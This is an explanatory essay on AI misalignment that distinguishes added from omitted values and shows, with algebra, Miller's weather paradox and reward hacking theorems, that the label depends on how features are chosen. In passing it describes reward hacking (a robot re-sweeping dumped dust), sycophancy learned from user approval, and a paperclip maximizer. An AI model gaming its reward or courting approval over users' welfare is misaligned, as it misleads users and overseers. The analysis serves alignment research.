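# Added and omitted values in AI when human and AI concepts do not match

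## Two ways an AI's values can be wrong, and why concepts matter

An artificial intelligence is misaligned when the outcomes it pursues are not the ones people want. Its faults seem to fall into two kinds. It has an *added value*, or spurious concern, if it cares about something for its own sake that humans do not value in that way. An example is an AI that makes paperclips for no further reason. It has an *omitted value*, or missing concern, if it is indifferent to something humans care about for its own sake, such as whether animals suffer.

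The words "for its own sake" matter in both definitions. An AI that gathers money only to cure a disease does not have an added value, because the money is a means. Saying that an AI "cares about" something means that its choices depend on that thing as they would if it had a preference about it. This does not imply that the AI has feelings.

### Utility functions, features, proxies and ontologies

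A *utility function* is a rule giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who scores every flat on the market out of ten and signs for the top scorer has a utility function over flats. The score usually rests on several *features* (or attributes), which are measurable aspects of an outcome, such as the rent or the walk to work. In the simplest version the agent multiplies each feature f by a weight w and adds up the results:

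U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Roboticists often use this form. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered workspace. Four features matter to the person it serves: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. The workspace also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The robot can measure its distance to each of these objects, but the true weight of those distances is zero.

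A *proxy* is a goal that an agent pursues in place of the intended one, usually because the two matched in training or measurement. A school that wants educated pupils but pays its teachers by exam results is using those results as a proxy. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) repeats a standard example from robotics. If the designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dust it collects, the robot's best strategy is to dump the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again.

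An *ontology* is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A cook classes the tomato as a vegetable, while a botanist classes it as a fruit. That difference is harmless in cooking, but differences in ontology can affect an agent's goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, points out that a designer may specify an agent's goal in terms of the things its ontology contains. If the agent then replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the human parallel of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that came from the old view of life stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new one.

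The last term is the *basis of values*, the list of features used to express an agent's values. For example, one can describe a rectangular room by its length and width, or by its floor area and proportions. Each pair of numbers determines the other, but the features listed are different. The word "basis" comes from mathematics. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) explains that any finite list of features truncates an infinite set of basis functions that could express every possible reward. The choice of features therefore limits which preferences a robot can learn, even with a more powerful learning method.

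### The two errors on a shared list

Suppose that one list of features describes both the human and the AI. Write hᵢ for the human's weight on feature i and aᵢ for the AI's weight on the same feature. The AI omits a value wherever hᵢ is not zero and aᵢ is. It adds a value wherever hᵢ is zero and aᵢ is not. With weights made up for the purpose, two faulty coffee robots might look like this:

| Feature | Human | Robot with an omission | Robot with an addition |
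|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from the person | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cup held upright | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance from the apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot with the omission will carry hot coffee past someone's face if that keeps the cup slightly further from the laptop. The robot with the addition protects the laptop and the person, but also avoids the apple. A third robot could have non-zero weights in the same rows as the human, but of the wrong size. It would then trade off the right things at the wrong rate, which is neither an omission nor an addition.

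A robot can miss a value because the people who teach it cannot attend to everything at once. Their demonstrations contain little information about the features they neglected, so the robot may learn to give those features no weight. An AI can also add a value because of a coincidence in its data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives the example of a car whose brake indicator comes on whenever the human driver brakes. A system that infers the driver's goals from such data could attach reward to the indicator, which no driver values. Merker and colleagues address omissions by having their robot ask the person about features that the teaching left underspecified, and additions by having it keep the weights of features it judges irrelevant close to zero. The robot can do both because they give it the candidate features at the start.

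### Boredom and paperclips

The best-known example of an omitted value comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He claims that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. To show how little needs to be missing, he imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. This mind finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. (He treats boredom as one value, though it may be several.) He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but does not care whether the discovery or friendship is real, and another that makes real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them. He claims that more than one possible "single blow" would be fatal to the future's value, but not that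 every loss would be.

Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of trying new things would not make every capable mind dislike repetition. An agent that explores only as a means to its goals will explore only as much as helps it reach them, and will spend the rest of its time on the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake and go on wanting it after it has stopped being useful. He regards that as a quirk of evolution that most possible minds would lack.

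The same essay describes the paperclip maximizer, an AI that chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It has one value that humans lack, since people want paperclips only for holding paper, and it gives no weight to anything humans do value. It seems frightening mostly because of these omissions. If it gave full human weight to everything humans value and also mildly liked paperclips, it would be more like a person who collects stationery.

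The distinction between added and omitted values matters largely because an AI with one extra hobby sounds safer than an AI with no concern for suffering. Humans have odd extra values too, and these can be harmless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones into the house just to prove a point about how varied human values are. They also warn against confusing an AI that has some human values with one that has all of them at a low weight. A value with a low weight can still affect what the AI does once its other values are satisfied, but a value with zero weight never can.

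Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the boredom case to happen. They think engineers skilled enough to give an AI every value except a taste for novelty would almost surely be able to stop it and add the missing one. The case shows what follows from a single omission in a mind powerful enough to get exactly what it wants.

The claim that value is fragile is still contested. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) repeats Katja Grace's point that losing boredom or consciousness is a rather special way of being slightly different from humans, so these cases do not show that every small difference is ruinous. He adds that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, would accept endless repetition of the best experience or a life of bliss inside a machine. The general argument for fragility is that two goals may agree on ordinary outcomes but diverge when an agent searches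 a far larger space for the outcome that maximizes one of them. Theorems on optimizing proxies make parts of this argument exact, but Carlsmith is right that the informal version leaves open when and why the goals diverge. How hard an AI optimizes also matters. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants that even small flaws may be a problem in an AI that optimizes very hard for long-term outcomes, but argues that an AI built to follow instructions safely can tolerate much more error.

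### Whose list?

All of these examples use the same table for the human and the AI, with rows chosen from human concepts such as boredom, friendship, and distance from the person. An AI that learned its concepts from data may divide the world differently. Bobu and colleagues call it "unreasonable to assume that robot and human representations will naturally align". They ask that a robot's representation capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant. This resembles a ban on omissions and additions, but it applies to what the robot can represent and leaves open what it values.

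*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) shows how easily human and AI concepts can diverge. People who are shown several red objects of one shape and told that these are "thneebs" will take the word to name the shape, while a neural network will more often take it to name the colour. Cotra notes that the network has made no logical error, since both interpretations fit the examples equally well.

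The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a company wants an assistant that looks after its users' welfare. It cannot measure welfare directly, so it trains the assistant on the approval users express, which tracks their welfare for most of training. Suppose the finished assistant values expressed approval for its own sake. Has it gained a concern for approval, or lost a concern for welfare?

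There is a good case for either description. Humans who want someone to do well do not usually want a thumbs-up as an end in itself, so the assistant appears to have added a value. But people do like to see others pleased. On that view, the assistant shares a human value and omits another, an interest in how the user's life goes after the conversation ends. The assistant has made both errors if "approval" and "welfare" are separate rows in the table, but its own concepts may not include that pair.

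Writers describe wrong values in AI both as added values and as omitted ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as an objective the model acquires as training gradually "internalizes agreeability as a latent objective". *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, emphasizes the long-term interests that optimizing for short-term approval neglects. Cotra combines both descriptions when she writes of an imagined journalism model that "only values approval without placing any value on truth".

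The example is based on an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. By this account, the training involved both an addition and a loss. But the account describes reward signals and behaviour, and does not establish that the model valued anything.

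Raters do not simply prefer flattery, either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimization against a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large sets of human comparisons between answers. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The assistant that values only approval is therefore a simplification. But the finding also shows how a model could learn the proxy, since a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn that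 agreement is rewarded in general.

"Added" and "omitted" describe an AI's goal, not its understanding of human values. An AI may be able to use the concept of welfare to predict people while its goal is written in quite different terms. The assistant in the example could accurately predict, in human terms, what would be good for a user and still choose the answer that wins approval, just as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's family does. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by maximizing her distance from its centre, which it does by blowing the building up. In a May 2024 note, he objected to readers who took this as a prediction that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people value. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters for what one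 would have to get such a system to want.

If the assistant's fault counts as an addition or an omission only because of how someone chose to write the list, then the label describes the list more than the assistant. The label would be better justified if one list had a better claim than the others, because it records what humans care about, follows divisions that exist in the world, or matches the AI's own internal workings. Is there a fact about which error an AI has made? And does the answer help predict what the AI will do, or how people could detect and repair the fault?

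## How a change of description turns an omission into an addition

A toy version of the approval-seeking assistant shows how much depends on the list. Split the good that the assistant does a user into two amounts, in the same unit: x is the good the user gets during the conversation, and y is the good the user gets afterwards. Humans value the total, x + y. The AI values only x. (The example and the algebra built on it come from no published source, but a reader can check every step by hand.)

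With x and y as the features, the human's weights are 1 and 1, and the AI's are 1 and 0. The AI omits y, so it gives no weight to what happens to users after they close the window. Most people would call that a missing concern.

### Four lists, four verdicts

We can describe the same outcomes with two other features: p = x + y, the total good, and q = x − y, which measures how far the good leans towards the conversation. No information is lost, since x = (p + q)/2 and y = (p − q)/2. Humans value p and give q no weight. The AI still values x, which equals (p + q)/2, so it gives equal weight to p and q. It cares about the user's total good, as humans do, but it has an added preference for getting that good early, a fault usually called impatience.

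Someone could also keep x and pair it with p. Humans then value only p and the AI values only x. The AI has replaced the good of the user with the good of the conversation, which is strictly one omission and one addition.

Finally, let m = −y and n = x + 2y. Here n is a welfare score that counts later good twice, and m is a correction that subtracts later good once. Humans apply the correction once, which gives m + n = x + y. The AI applies it twice, which gives 2m + n = x. Both give weight to both features, so under this description the AI has neither omitted nor added anything, and its only error is giving the correction too much weight.

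| Features | Humans value | The AI values | The AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x + y | x | omits y |
| p and q | p | ½p + ½q | adds q |
| x and p | p | x | replaces p with x |
| m and n | m + n | 2m + n | gives m too much weight |

The verdict can change because a weight depends on the whole list. The weight on a feature is the amount by which utility rises when that feature goes up by one and *the other features on the list* stay fixed. The human weight on x is 1 when the other feature is y and 0 when the other feature is p. If later good stays fixed, more good during the conversation raises the total, and humans welcome it. If the total stays fixed, more good during the conversation means equally less later good, and humans are indifferent to the exchange. Human preferences are the same in both cases, so the question "do humans care about x?" is incomplete until we specify what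 else stays fixed.

The philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes three ways of building a proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), and we can use them to name most of these verdicts. A *subset proxy* depends on only some of the features that the true utility depends on. A second kind keeps all the features but simplifies their weights, as when someone who does not know how much two goods matter just adds them up. A *correlated proxy* depends on different features altogether, which someone uses because they believe those features correlate with the ones that matter.

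The AI in the example is a subset proxy if the features are x and y, and a correlated proxy if they are x and p. If they are m and n, it is a *tradeoff proxy*, which depends on all the right features but trades them off at different rates. (This definition is slightly wider than Neth's, because the wrong weights need not be simpler than the right ones.) If the features are p and q, the proxy has every feature the true utility has and an extra one, and none of Neth's three kinds covers that case. The paper's formal model concerns subset proxies, which by definition depend on fewer features than the true utility, so it doesn't cover a proxy that depends on more.

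The school that pays its teachers by exam results can be redescribed in the same way, without any change in the teachers' incentives. The results are a subset proxy if doing well in exams is part of being educated, but a correlated proxy if exams are worthless in themselves and success in them merely goes along with education.

### The AI does the same thing under every list

Suppose the AI can bring about any nonnegative x and y with x² + y² ≤ 100. Once x² + y² reaches 100, more of one good means less of the other. The AI wants the largest possible x, so it picks x = 10 and y = 0. Humans get a total of 10 from this.

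They could have had more. Since (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2(x² + y²), which is at most 200, the total x + y is at most √200, or about 14.14. It reaches that maximum when x and y are both about 7.07. The AI therefore delivers about 71% of the maximum.

To work with p and q instead, we have to translate the limits as well as the goals. The condition x² + y² ≤ 100 becomes p² + q² ≤ 200, and the ban on negative amounts becomes a rule that q must lie between −p and p. Under those limits the AI maximizes ½p + ½q by choosing p = 10 and q = 10, which is the same outcome as before. In terms of m and n, that outcome is m = 0 and n = 10.

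All four formulas assign each outcome the same number, so they lead to the same choices from any set of options, including gambles. However long an observer watched the AI, they could not tell from its choices whether it had the omission or the addition.

### Are some of these lists cheating?

A reader could fairly object that nobody thinks in terms of m and n, since one counts later good twice and the other only corrects for the double counting. But this objection doesn't apply to q, because people often complain about impatience.

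More natural concepts than m and n can also produce a verdict of "wrong weights only". We can sort the user's good by kind rather than by time, into pleasure (u) and understanding (v). If four-fifths of any pleasure arrives during the conversation and one-fifth afterwards, and the proportions are reversed for understanding, then x = 0.8u + 0.2v and y = 0.2u + 0.8v, and the total is u + v. Humans value pleasure and understanding equally, while the AI values pleasure four times as much as understanding. In this description the AI has no missing or spurious concern, and its fault is that it gives pleasure too much weight. The outcome it prefers, x = 10 and y = 0, is about 13.3 units of pleasure and −3.3 of understanding, so the user leaves delighted but slightly more confused than before.

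Which quantities look contrived also depends on which ones you learned first. Someone brought up on m and n would have to define x as n + 2m, and might find that definition contrived. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, makes this point about a similar change of variables for degrees of belief, where the quantities of each vocabulary look equally contrived from within the other. Algebra alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, and when Nelson Goodman and David Lewis argued that some predicates are better than others, they appealed to human practice and the structure of the world, respectively.

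### Only proportionality survives

Nothing about the example is special. Take any list of k features, write their values as a column f, and write an agent's weights as a row w, so that its utility is U = wf. A new list is g = Mf, where M is an invertible matrix, meaning that one can recover the old features from the new ones. Since f = M⁻¹g, the same utility is

U = (wM⁻¹)g

and the weights on the new list are wM⁻¹. Now let h be the human's weights and a the AI's, and suppose that neither row is a multiple of the other. Choose any other two rows of k weights, h\* and a\*, that are not multiples of each other either. Then some new list turns h into h\* and a into a\*.

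The proof is standard linear algebra. Add further rows beneath h and a until there are k rows, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. These form an invertible matrix W. Do the same for h\* and a\* to get W\*. Let M = (W\*)⁻¹W, which is invertible because both of its factors are. Then

WM⁻¹ = WW⁻¹W\* = W\*

and the top two rows of this equation are hM⁻¹ = h\* and aM⁻¹ = a\*, as required.

So a critic can choose the verdict first and then find features that produce it. To get an omission, the critic looks for features that give human weights of (1, 1) and AI weights of (1, 0), with zeros for any remaining features. To get an addition, the critic looks for features that give human weights of (1, 0) and AI weights of (1, 1), again with zeros for the rest. The critic can also choose the number of errors. With twenty features, the same AI can have one omission, nineteen omissions, or nineteen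 additions and no omissions, depending on which features the critic picks.

The exception is an AI whose weights are a multiple of the human's. If a = ch for some number c, then aM⁻¹ = c(hM⁻¹), so the AI's weights are c times the human's on every list. When c is positive, the AI ranks all outcomes exactly as humans do, and no choice of features can make it look faulty. When c is negative, it ranks them in the reverse order, and this shows on every list. When c is zero, it is indifferent between all outcomes and omits every human value on any list. For utilities of this simple kind, whether the AI shares human preferences does not depend on the choice of features, although whether it has added or omitted a value does.

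The critic's freedom is limited, because the list chosen for one AI also determines how others are classified. Suppose a second AI values only y, the good that comes after the conversation. With x and y as the features, the two AIs have different omissions. With p and q, the second AI values ½p − ½q, so both AIs have the same addition, q, but with opposite signs. The first is too keen on quick results and the second too keen on delay. A critic who keeps to one list can therefore classify any number of AIs consistently, but still lacks a reason why that list is the right one.

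### Adding a measure of distance

The algebra so far has not included a distance between outcomes. With one, we can define the angle between the human's weights and the AI's, and a small angle would mean that they want nearly the same thing. The textbook formula for the cosine of this angle multiplies the two rows of weights feature by feature, adds the results, and divides by the product of the rows' lengths.

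Applying this recipe blindly makes the problem worse. It gives an angle of 45° with x and y, 45° with p and q, 90° with x and p, and about 18° with m and n. The AI therefore seems to have nothing in common with humans when described with x and p, but seems nearly human when described with m and n. The angles differ because the recipe treats the features in each list as perpendicular directions with units of equal length, which cannot be true of all four lists at once.

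The remedy is to fix the measure once and translate it along with the features. Suppose one unit of x and one unit of y are perpendicular steps of equal length. The correct product for the weights on a new list is then h\*MMᵀa\*ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and the lengths need the same adjustment. For x and p, the matrix MMᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The product is 1 and the lengths are √2 and 1, so the cosine is 1/√2 and the angle is 45°. The other lists also give 45°. The cosine of 45°, about 0.71, is the share of the best possible total that the AI delivered in the example.

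But an angle of 45° between two arrows does not determine whether the second arrow has lost a component or gained one. By the same measure, p and q are also perpendicular, and their units are the same length as each other. A rule that features must be perpendicular would exclude the pair x and p and the pair m and n, but it would keep both the list on which the AI omits a value and the list on which it adds one.

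### Miller's weather

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in the 1970s. Karl Popper wanted to say that science can progress by replacing one false theory with another that is closer to the truth, which requires a way to measure closeness. The logician Pavel Tichý proposed, in effect, counting the things a theory gets wrong. The philosopher David Miller replied in 1974 with an example about the weather, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out in detail.

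Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. Miller introduces two new words. A day is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or else neither, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or else neither. Today is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Here are three false forecasts in both vocabularies:

| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
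| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other. Calling the new words compounds of the old ones doesn't remove the problem because, as the encyclopedia points out, the definitions work just as well in reverse. For example, a day is rainy if it is both hot and Minnesotan, or neither. But of the eight possible forecasts, which Eyre (2024) tabulates in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, only the top and bottom ones in the table above change their score.

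*The accuracy of predictions* (Miller, 1975) extends the argument to theories that predict numbers, which brings it even closer to the case of x and y. In a version that Popper published, one theory misses the true values of two quantities by 0.1 and 0, while a rival misses them by 0.15 and 0.225. We can replace each quantity with a weighted sum of the two, and we can always recover the original quantities from these sums. Measured by the new quantities, the first theory is off by 0.2 and 0.3, and its rival by only 0.075 and 0. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) reports that Popper felt tempted to say that "physics is tottering". He did not believe that it was, but he knew of no general way around the problem.

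Miller later used an uncontrived case, comparing the length and breadth of a rectangle with its area and perimeter. Suppose a room is 34 feet by 23. Ann estimates 33 by 22, so she is out by one foot each way. Bob estimates 36 by 21, so he is out by two feet each way. But Ann is out by 56 square feet on the area and 4 feet on the perimeter, while Bob is out by only 26 square feet on the area and gets the perimeter exactly right. Ann's estimate is therefore more useful for fitting a sofa, and Bob's for buying carpet and skirting board.

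The parallel with values is close but imperfect. An entirely true forecast has no errors in either vocabulary, just as an AI with the human's weights has no errors on any list of features. When a forecast is partly false, Miller's change of vocabulary alters the number of errors, whereas when an AI's weights differ from the human's, a change of features can also alter the kind of error.

There are several kinds of reply to Miller, and some carry over to values better than others. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends Tichý by arguing that it was a mistake to demand the same answer in every vocabulary, since nobody objects that a length is one number in metres and another in yards. On this view, errors are always relative to a system of concepts, and one should put two theories into the same system before comparing them. The analogy with length is weaker than it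 seems, because switching from metres to yards never changes which of two planks is longer, whereas Miller's change of vocabulary changes which of two forecasts is better.

Eyre answers that closeness only means something relative to the uncertainty in a measurement or prediction. If the errors in the original quantities are independent and equally large, they will be correlated and unequal in the new quantities, and any comparison in the new quantities has to account for this. In Popper's example, the rival theory then fits about 7.3 times worse than the first, whichever quantities one uses. Eyre treats the weather example the same way, after turning hot, rainy and windy into matters of degree, and Tichý's ranking survives. This again relies on a fixed measure of distance, and it has the same weakness. Eyre concedes that if the errors were instead equal and independent for the Minnesotan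 and Arizonan quantities, Miller's ranking would be the correct one. Scientists can study their instruments to find out which assumption holds, but it is much less clear what one would study to learn how long a step in later good is compared with a step in present good, and even a firm answer would give only the angle.

Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, accepts Miller's result for false quantitative theories but would compare such theories by the soundness of the measurements that produced them. Someone could likewise judge an AI by whether the training that produced its goal was a good way to instil human values. That is a sensible question, but a bad training process could omit human values, add other values, or do both.

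The most direct reply is that some words are better than others. "Hot", "rainy" and "windy" may pick out genuine features of the world, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are artificial combinations of them. But people then need to know which words are the genuine ones before they can count anything. Suppose a forecaster learns only that it is raining. If the ordinary words are the right ones, the forecast "not hot, rainy, windy" must be closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because they differ only about rain. If Miller's words are the right ones, that no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there might be evidence about which words are genuine, for example if only the genuine features take part in cause and effect. There might be similar evidence about words for values, but people would need to know which of those words are genuine before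 they could count the values on a list.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies are not translations of each other. In the ordinary vocabulary, a hot, rainy, windy day differs from a cold, rainy, windy one in only one respect, while the matching descriptions in Miller's vocabulary differ in all three. Tichý took the distances between possibilities to be part of what the possibilities are, so sentences that imply different distances between them cannot mean the same thing. This is awkward for science, because two teams could watch the same sky and report what looks like the same forecast, with one team close to the truth and the other far from it. For values, it would mean that the AI that neglects the user's future and the AI that is merely impatient are different agents, even though they agree about every outcome and make the same choices.

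## Defining the two errors by which outcomes an agent treats as equal

Two AIs that rank every outcome and every gamble in the same way seem to have the same values, so a definition of their faults should depend only on how they rank things. The most promising definition of this kind is based on which outcomes an agent treats as equal. An AI omits something if it is indifferent between two outcomes that humans rank, and adds something if it ranks two outcomes that humans treat as equal. For example, an AI with no concern for animals is indifferent between two farms that differ only in how much the animals suffer. An AI that likes paperclips prefers one of two offices that differ only in how many paperclips are in a drawer.

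More exactly, let h(o) be the human utility of an outcome o, and a(o) the AI's utility. Two outcomes o and o′ show

- an omission if h(o) ≠ h(o′) but a(o) = a(o′),
- an addition if h(o) = h(o′) but a(o) ≠ a(o′),
- a reversal if h(o) > h(o′) but a(o) < a(o′).

An AI's fault is a *pure omission* if some pairs of outcomes show omissions and no pair shows an addition or a reversal. It is a *pure addition* if some pairs show additions and no pair shows an omission or a reversal.

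These definitions don't mention features, so which errors an AI makes doesn't depend on how the features are listed. The AI that values only the good a user gets during a conversation now makes both errors, because it is indifferent to later good and, when the total is the same, prefers that more of it come during the conversation.

The coffee robot that ignores its distance from the person also makes both errors, although the table of weights showed only an omission. The person gives a weight of 2 to distance from the laptop and 3 to distance from themselves. If the robot moves the cup three units further from the laptop and two units closer to the person, the person gains 6 and loses 6, so they are indifferent to the move. The robot counts only the gain and strictly prefers the move. The same happens whenever humans would give up some of what the AI neglects for enough of something it values,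 because at some rate of exchange humans are indifferent to the trade while the AI still prefers it.

### Hackable rewards, simplifications and refinements

The most useful theorems for judging whether any AI's fault is purely an omission or purely an addition come from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They study reward hacking, where optimizing an imperfect reward function leads to poor results under the true one. They consider proxies that leave out part of the true reward, but do not contrast omitted values with added ones, so applying their theorems to that distinction is an inference.

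A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable* if one policy is better than another under the first function but worse under the second, and *unhackable* otherwise. Whether they are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent can choose from.

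Two reward functions that form an unhackable pair may still disagree about which outcomes are tied, so the two errors need a narrower definition. A reward function is a *simplification* of another if it never reverses the other's preferences, keeps all of its ties, and adds at least one new tie. The original is then a *refinement* of the simplified one. If the original expresses human values and the AI has the simplified version, the AI's error is a pure omission. If the AI has the original and the simplified version expresses human values, the error is a pure addition.

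Skalse and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable, because one combination scores higher than another on the proxy only if it includes more of the attic and bedroom. Adding the kitchen to the lower-scoring combination can at most make their true rewards equal. If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the two clean rooms, so this pair is hackable.

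Even the proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean kitchen, while the owner values them equally. Judged by which outcomes are treated as equal, leaving out the kitchen is both an omission and an addition.

A proxy with the wrong weights can pass where this one fails. In another of the paper's examples, the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], so the robot just counts clean rooms, although some matter more to the owner. The owner never values two combinations of rooms equally, and the proxy never reverses the owner's preferences, but it treats all single rooms as equal. Its error is therefore a pure omission, even though it gives weight to every room. (If the kitchen were worth 3, the pair would be hackable, since the owner would prefer the kitchen alone to the other two rooms together.) The test of ties is exact, but its definition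 of an omission differs slightly from what most people mean by a missing concern.

### A gamble that reverses the preference

So far the robot has chosen between fixed combinations of rooms. Real agents rarely know exactly what their actions will cause, so they also need preferences between gambles. The standard assumption is that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

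Suppose a parcel can arrive today (A), arrive tomorrow (B) or get lost (C). Humans value these outcomes at 2, 1 and 0. A courier's scheduling AI values only same-day delivery, so it assigns them 1, 0 and 0. If we consider only the three certain outcomes, this is a pure omission, because the AI is indifferent between a late parcel and a lost one but otherwise ranks the outcomes as humans do.

Now suppose the AI can choose between delivering the parcel tomorrow for certain and taking a route with a 25% chance of delivering it today and a 75% chance of losing it.

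| | Tomorrow for certain | 25% today, 75% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 0.5 |
| The AI | 0 | 0.25 |

When the chance of same-day delivery is above zero and below one half, humans prefer the certain delivery and the AI prefers the gamble, so the omission already includes a reversed preference. At exactly one half, humans are indifferent between the gamble and the late parcel, but the AI still prefers the gamble. This preference is an addition, so an AI that seemed only to lack a concern for late parcels also has a preference for risk that humans do not share.

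If we swap the two agents, humans care only about same-day delivery, while the AI also places some value on a late parcel. Over the three certain outcomes, the AI's error is now purely one of addition. It prefers the late parcel to the 25% gamble, and humans prefer the gamble. The swap changes whose values are the standard, but not which choices the two agents disagree about.

### Why this happens with every pair of utilities

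Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A reward function is trivial if it gives all the available policies the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank those policies the same way. Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are equivalent if they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

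The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an agent that can remember what it has done. Suppose that neither function is trivial and that the pair is unhackable. Among the policies that are best under the first function, the one that does best under the second is then best under both. Any policy that did better under the second function would do worse under the first, which would be a reversal. The same reasoning shows that some policy is worst under both.

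Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin at the start and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under both functions. Any other policy is exactly as good as the mixture with λ = α under the first function and the mixture with λ = β under the second, for some α and β. If α were 0.4 and β were 0.6, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would be better than the policy under the first function and worse under the second. Whenever α and β differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them produces such a reversal, so they must be equal. Both functions therefore place every policy at the same point between worst and best, so they rank all policies the same way.

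This argument does not work for an agent that looks only at its present situation. Such an agent has no memory, so in a hallway it can't toss a coin once and then walk left or right to the end. It can only toss a new coin at every step, which leads to quite different behavior. The paper's full proof therefore uses geometry, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the policies that tie with a given policy under one reward function lie on a flat surface. If the two functions have different surfaces through the same point, some nearby policy is better under one function and worse under the other. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surfaces, and so the same ties. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic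 ones, since both sets contain an open set.

For gambles over outcomes, simple algebra shows exactly what becomes of pure omissions and additions. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) includes a lemma which implies that if one linear function is zero wherever another is zero, it must be a multiple of the other. Suppose that an AI adds nothing, so it is indifferent between two gambles whenever humans are. Applying the lemma to differences between gambles gives

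a = c·h + d

for some numbers c and d. As with proportional weights, the AI then shares all human preferences, reverses them all or, if c is zero, has none. The only AI that omits something without adding anything is therefore one that cares about nothing at all. By the same argument with the agents swapped, an AI can add something without omitting anything only if humans care about nothing.

The test of ties therefore does not depend on the choice of features, but it has a serious drawback. An AI that cares about something makes both errors unless it agrees with humans about everything or wants the exact opposite. If it wants the exact opposite, it makes neither error, because it treats the same outcomes as equal as humans do. It would be odd to say that such an AI has no added or missing values, which suggests that reversals matter more than ties.

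### Finite choices and small disagreements

Theorem 1 does not apply if the agent has only finitely many policies. For that case, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original function into its negative. Before any preference reverses, at least one must become a tie, and the function at that point is the partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition. The original version fails if every policy amounts to a mixture of the same two, such as always, never or sometimes taking the risky route. A reward function can then only favour more risk, favour less risk or be indifferent, so two non-trivial reward functions cannot partly disagree.

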